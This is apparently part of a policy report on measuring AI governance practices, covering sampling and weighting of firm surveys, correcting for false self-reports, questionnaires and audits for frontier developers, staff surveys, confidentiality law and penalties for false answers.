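### A survey of firms that use AI

Suppose a government wants to know how many of 50,000 firms have a particular AI control, and 500 of the firms are large. It would draw a probability sample, in which every firm has a known chance of selection, from an official register, so that firms keen on AI could not add themselves. If it picked 2,000 firms at random from the whole register, only about 20 would be large. It could instead survey all 500 large firms and pick 1,500 of the other 49,500 at random, so that each smaller firm in the sample represented 33 firms.

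If 60% of the large firms and 10% of the sampled small firms have the control, and each sampled small firm represents 33 small firms, the estimate for all 50,000 firms is 300 + (150 × 33) = 5,250, or 10.5%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 22.5%.

About ten core questions would be compulsory. A longer list would risk careless answers, and nearly half the participants in the 2026 British survey did not complete the full version. Questions about newer topics, such as AI agents, could stay voluntary and change every few months, so the government would keep the speed that made the British surveys useful.

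The core questions should keep the same wording from year to year. If one had to change, the government would split the sample at random between the old and new versions for a year. With 1,000 firms answering each version, it could measure the effect of the new wording to within about five percentage points. The government could also survey half of the firms again the following year to see how many had since adopted a control.

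Each firm would name a respondent with access to the records behind its answers. At a randomly chosen tenth of firms, an engineer could answer the same questions separately from the compliance office. Inspectors would then ask a validation sample of firms, including a few that never replied, for records showing that their controls operate.

### Correcting for controls that firms don't have

To correct the survey for wrong answers, the government needs two numbers from the inspections. Sensitivity is the share of firms with a control that report having it. Specificity is the share of firms without the control that report not having it. Medical researchers use the same numbers to describe how often a test is right. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the correction from the two groups that answer "yes", which are the firms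 that have the control and say so and the firms that lack it but claim it:

reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that 400 firms answer and 84% report having someone accountable for AI, the same share as in the British survey of 2024. Inspectors find that every firm with an accountable person says so, but that 40% of firms without one also claim to have one. Sensitivity is then 100% and specificity is 60%:

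(0.84 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 ÷ 0.60 = 73%

The result depends heavily on how many firms make false claims. If 20% of the firms without an accountable person claimed to have one, the true share of firms with one would be 80%. If 60% made the false claim, the true share would be 60%, and if 80% did, it would be only 20%. At 90% the formula gives minus 60%, which is impossible. An inspectors' figure of 90% can't be right for this survey, because if it were, at least 90% of firms would have answered "yes". If firms without the control claim it as often as firms with it report it, the formula divides by zero and the answers contain no information about the true share.

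The government has to estimate specificity from the firms that lack an accountable person. These firms are a minority, so inspectors would need about 75 random visits to find 20 of them. With 20, the 73% would have a margin of error of about 11 points, and with ten, about 15. If the government knew the specificity exactly, the margin would be about six points.

An 11-point margin gives a range of roughly 62% to 85%. The top of that range makes little sense, because it is above the uncorrected 84% even though the inspectors have already found eight false claims. The usual formula for the margin is unreliable with so few firms, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that its intervals are known to perform poorly. Ignoring the uncertainty would still be worse. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity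 in prevalence studies*, object to treating the two numbers as certain when they are only estimates.

In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test gave a false positive for one of 32 people without HIV. Because of that one result, correcting for the test's errors cut the estimate by more than half, to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

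The government could get a more precise estimate from its 75 visits by sending inspectors only to firms that answered "yes". They would confirm about 87% of those claims. Multiplying that by the 84% of firms that answered "yes" again gives 73%, with a margin of error of about seven points. This works because, in this example, firms with the control never deny having it. In practice, inspectors should also visit a few of the firms that answered "no".

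The formula with sensitivity and specificity is more useful for correcting a later survey with one year's inspection results, because as a control spreads, a larger share of "yes" answers will be true even if firms without it exaggerate as often as before. But firms may answer more carefully after seeing inspectors at work, so the government should repeat the inspections every few years. If small firms exaggerate more than large ones, each group needs its own correction.

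### Questions for about ten developers

A survey of every frontier developer, rather than a sample, needs a complete list of them. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have exceeded California's computing threshold, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A survey body relying on public information might therefore have left out Anthropic and Google. Companies should have to register, as New York will require, and to confirm when they have nothing to report for a quarter. The threshold also needs regular review. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier developer.

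Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments specify both a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The same rule would improve a questionnaire:

| Question | What the company attaches | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| When did each new model enter wide internal use, and when did its risk assessment finish? | The assessment and the access records | Timestamps in the test logs |
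| Which planned safety tests did the company skip or shorten? | The original test plan and the results | One test, repeated on the released model |
| Who approved the release, and did anyone object? | The signed decision and the papers behind it | Interviews with people who attended the meeting |
| When did staff last practise shutting a model down, and what went wrong? | The record of the exercise | Interviews with people who took part |

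Suppose each developer answers 60 such questions a year, and reviewers check ten of its answers at random. If six of the 60 are false, the reviewers have a 68% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 17%. Random checks will therefore probably catch a developer that exaggerates often, but probably miss one that tells a single important lie. Every year, reviewers should check the few most important answers, such as whether a release followed the developer's own rules.

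Auditors can go further by repeating some of the company's own safety tests and confirming that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues propose these checks for the second of their assurance levels.

The programme needs a broader definition of an incident than California's, and more detailed reports. On the state's form, companies give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It would be useful to add when the event began, when the company noticed it and who noticed it. A company that learns of most incidents from customers probably has weak monitoring, even if it reports few incidents. Reviewers would also search a random sample of logs for incidents the company missed.

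### Asking employees

Employees can provide a second account of what happens inside a developer. A government could send a confidential survey to all of a developer's technical and safety staff, including contractors. The developer would supply the list of names but never learn who had replied. The survey should ask about events rather than opinions. For example, it could ask whether, in the past year, the employee saw a release go ahead before a required safety test had finished.

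Suppose 240 of a company's 400 staff reply, and 24 of them answer "yes". They may all have seen the same release, or each may have seen a different one, so the survey can't count skipped tests. But if the company has reported that it skipped none, auditors have good reason to examine every release. If only one employee answers "yes", that person may have misunderstood the test plan or been the only one who knew about the problem.

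The coin method from the bribery studies would work better here than with ten companies, but with 240 replies its margin of error would still be about 13 points, too wide to detect something that one employee in ten had seen. A direct question with strong confidentiality is probably better. Even then, staff who own shares have a reason to protect the company, and members of a small team may fear being identified by their answers. The government should publish no results for groups of fewer than about ten people.

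A whistleblower channel serves a different purpose from a survey, because one well-informed employee can reveal something that the survey questions don't cover. But the Institute for Law and AI points out that SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't extend to contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often rely on contractors to test their models. California's labour commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliating. An employee can also sue for damages, which is probably the greater deterrent.

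SB 53 requires large developers to tell their boards every quarter about internal whistleblower reports and what the company did in response. A government could ask for the number of these reports with little extra work, but the number alone would be hard to interpret, because a company with no reports may have no problems or may have staff who don't trust the channel. The staff survey could help distinguish the two by asking employees whether they know about the channel and would use it.

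### A yearly calendar

| When | Firms that use AI | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| January | The government updates the register and draws the sample | Companies file a return for the previous quarter |
| February–March | Firms answer, and staff telephone those that don't | Reviewers check randomly chosen answers |
| April–June | Inspectors visit the validation sample | Companies file a return, employees answer the staff survey, and auditors begin work |
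| July–September | Statisticians correct the results | Companies file a return, reviewers search logs for missing incidents, and auditors finish |
| October–November | The government publishes the reported and corrected figures | Companies file a return and check their entries for factual errors before publication |
| December | Interviewers test new wording | The government revises its definitions and optional questions |
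| At any time | Firms answer voluntary questions about new uses | Companies report incidents, employees report concerns, and auditors return after a major release or serious incident |

Some of this matches the yearly and quarterly duties that large developers already have under SB 53. The federal accord of September 2026 is much looser. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the American approach as self-regulatory. The companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that their outside auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could say for years that an audit was under way.

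The calendar includes several instruments because none of them can answer every question.

| Question | Most suitable instrument |
|---|---|
| How many firms use AI, and how fast is that changing? | A sample survey with fixed questions |
| How many firms carry out the controls they report? | Inspections of a validation sample |
| Did a developer follow its own rules before a release? | An audit of its decision records |
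| How many incidents did a developer miss or leave out? | A search of randomly chosen logs |
| Do employees feel able to object? | A confidential staff survey |
| Is a company hiding something? | A whistleblower channel, backed by the power to inspect |
| Could a model help someone build a weapon? | Tests of the model itself |

### One body for statistics and enforcement, or two

Statisticians have long wanted to keep firms' answers from enforcement agencies, which have often tried to get them. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2005) describes a dispute in the early years of the US Census Bureau. The secretary in charge of the Bureau ordered it to show manufacturers' returns to officials investigating large corporations. The Bureau's director refused, because it had promised secrecy, and the cabinet sided with him.

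Oil companies later had less protection. Around 1990 the Justice Department was investigating price-fixing and asked the government's energy statistics agency for individual companies' data. The agency refused, and the investigation closed without the data. But in March 1991 the department ruled that the agency had to give such data to any federal agency that wanted it for official use. According to Justice Powell's dissent in the Supreme Court case *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981), the same statistics agency made 27 energy companies respond to 7,200 individual requests for information and passed the data to antitrust enforcers when they asked. Those companies were almost as small a group as today's frontier AI developers.

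A law can greatly strengthen a promise of confidentiality. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) of 2002 covers answers that a US agency collects under a pledge to use them only for statistics. An official who wilfully discloses such answers faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both, according to the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents*. The law also bars regulatory and law enforcement uses of the answers and their disclosure under freedom of information law, according to a presentation published by the FCSM, a committee of federal statisticians. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) used CIPSEA to protect 11 surveys in 2018, according to its *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019).

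This history is strong evidence that firms have reason to worry about who will read their answers, but weaker evidence that secrecy makes them honest. Congress found that declining trust in confidentiality pledges harms the accuracy and completeness of statistics, but Anderson and Seltzer don't measure the effect. In the bribery surveys, many managers concealed what they had done even though the interviewers had no power to punish anyone.

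The case for having one body both survey and regulate developers is that confidentiality rules can prevent officials from acting on what they learn. Suppose a developer admits in a confidential survey that it has lost track of a copy of a dangerous model. A statistician who passed that answer to the safety regulator without the developer's consent could go to prison. With only about ten companies, almost any detailed table could reveal which company gave which answer, so a strict confidentiality pledge would leave little to publish. A body that can both ask questions and demand records can also check suspicious answers without making the company explain itself twice.

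American statistical agencies are also poorly placed to take on new work. In *2026 Midyear Update*, Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) found that all 13 main agencies had lost staff since January 2025, and that six had lost at least a third. Only six had permanent heads in July 2026. The Commerce Department has restricted the methods that the Census Bureau can use to hide respondents' identities in published data.

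On balance, it is better to keep the survey of many firms separate from supervision. The survey needs candid answers from each firm but publishes only totals, so the government loses little by pledging to keep individual answers confidential. The drawback is that inspectors who visit the validation sample could not report a bad firm to its supervisor, who would have to find it through separate inspections. For frontier developers, a single supervisory body makes more sense, because the government needs to act on individual answers.

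The staff survey is an exception and should have its own pledge. That pledge would protect the employees who answer, not the company, so statisticians could probably still give auditors totals for each company.

Separation doesn't require a new agency. An order from the White House budget office, OMB (1997), allowed either a purely statistical agency or a separate statistical unit within a larger one. The National Academies' *Practice 8* recommends that statisticians control the storage and processing of confidential data so that other officials can't access the data. Recent rules also require statistical units to stay separate from their parent agencies' law enforcement and policymaking. Inspectors general will first review compliance on or after 10 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units,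 the Trust Regulation* (2025). Under either arrangement, the government should tell firms before they answer who will be able to use the information.

### Naming companies or publishing totals

For the many firms that use AI, publishing totals is enough. Nobody needs to know which of 50,000 firms lack a policy, and naming firms would discourage them from admitting that they lack one.

The argument for naming frontier developers is much stronger, because there are so few of them that readers could usually identify them anyway. Customers and investors also have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a particular company follows its own safety framework. However, a named company that admits a weakness can lose business to one that stays vague, as OpenAI's experience with the Future of Life Institute suggests. Publishing some details would also help attackers.

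A government could publish companies' names alongside their answers about completed actions, such as the date of the latest audit and whether the company completed every required test. It could withhold details of an unfixed weakness until an agreed date, then publish them even if the problem remained unfixed. It should also list the questions each named company left unanswered. Because publication can damage a company, Brundage and colleagues rightly want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing an auditor's conclusions.

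### Penalties for false answers and leniency for admitted gaps

Without penalties for false answers, a company loses little by exaggerating, but harsh penalties will lead its lawyers to write answers that nobody can prove false and that give the government almost no information. California's SB 53 penalises false statements but exempts those that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable under the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, though it may also protect a company that avoided finding out the truth. Requiring a named person to consult the records would make it harder for the company to claim it didn't know.

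In Kaplow and Shavell's model, lower penalties for companies that confess bring in information that inspectors would otherwise have to find. The objection is that a company could use this leniency to admit the same gap every year without fixing it. The EPA guards against this by excluding repeated violations from leniency.

AI developers could receive leniency only for gaps they admit before reviewers announce which answers they will check, and only if they fix those gaps by an agreed date. Leniency should not cover harm that has already happened. A company that later discovers a wrong answer should have a short period to correct it without penalty and face a larger fine if it fails to do so, which would discourage delays like MORSECORP's.

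Even if the regulator is lenient, customers or injured people could use a company's admission against it in court. Full legal immunity would probably lead to more admissions, but it would be unfair to people the company had harmed.

### Burden, and the gaming of fixed questions

Sampling largely answers the objection, often raised by firms, that surveys take too much time, at least for small firms. In the design above, a small firm has a 3% chance of selection each year, so it would be surveyed about once every 33 years on average. If each of the 2,000 firms took three hours to answer, the total would be 6,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people.

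Developers have a better case against long questionnaires, because the people who can answer detailed questions about safety tests are often the people who run them, and answering could leave them less time for testing. The government should accept documents that the company has already written for California or the European Union, and ask only for the information they leave out. Some extra work is still reasonable, because it can reveal problems such as a developer being unable to find out quickly who approved a release.

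The main drawback of keeping questions fixed is that companies learn to satisfy only the wording. If the survey asks for the date of the last emergency exercise, a developer can hold a ten-minute exercise each December. But changing the questions every year would make trends impossible to measure, and companies could not prepare the right records in advance. Some preparation for the survey is also useful, such as when a company holds a serious exercise only because the government asks about it.

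A programme can keep its core questions public and constant while adding a few others that change each year and remain secret until the government sends them out. Random checks of the records would also help to expose token compliance. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing models in secure environments where the company can't watch or influence the auditors' work, so that it can't train a model to pass their particular tests.
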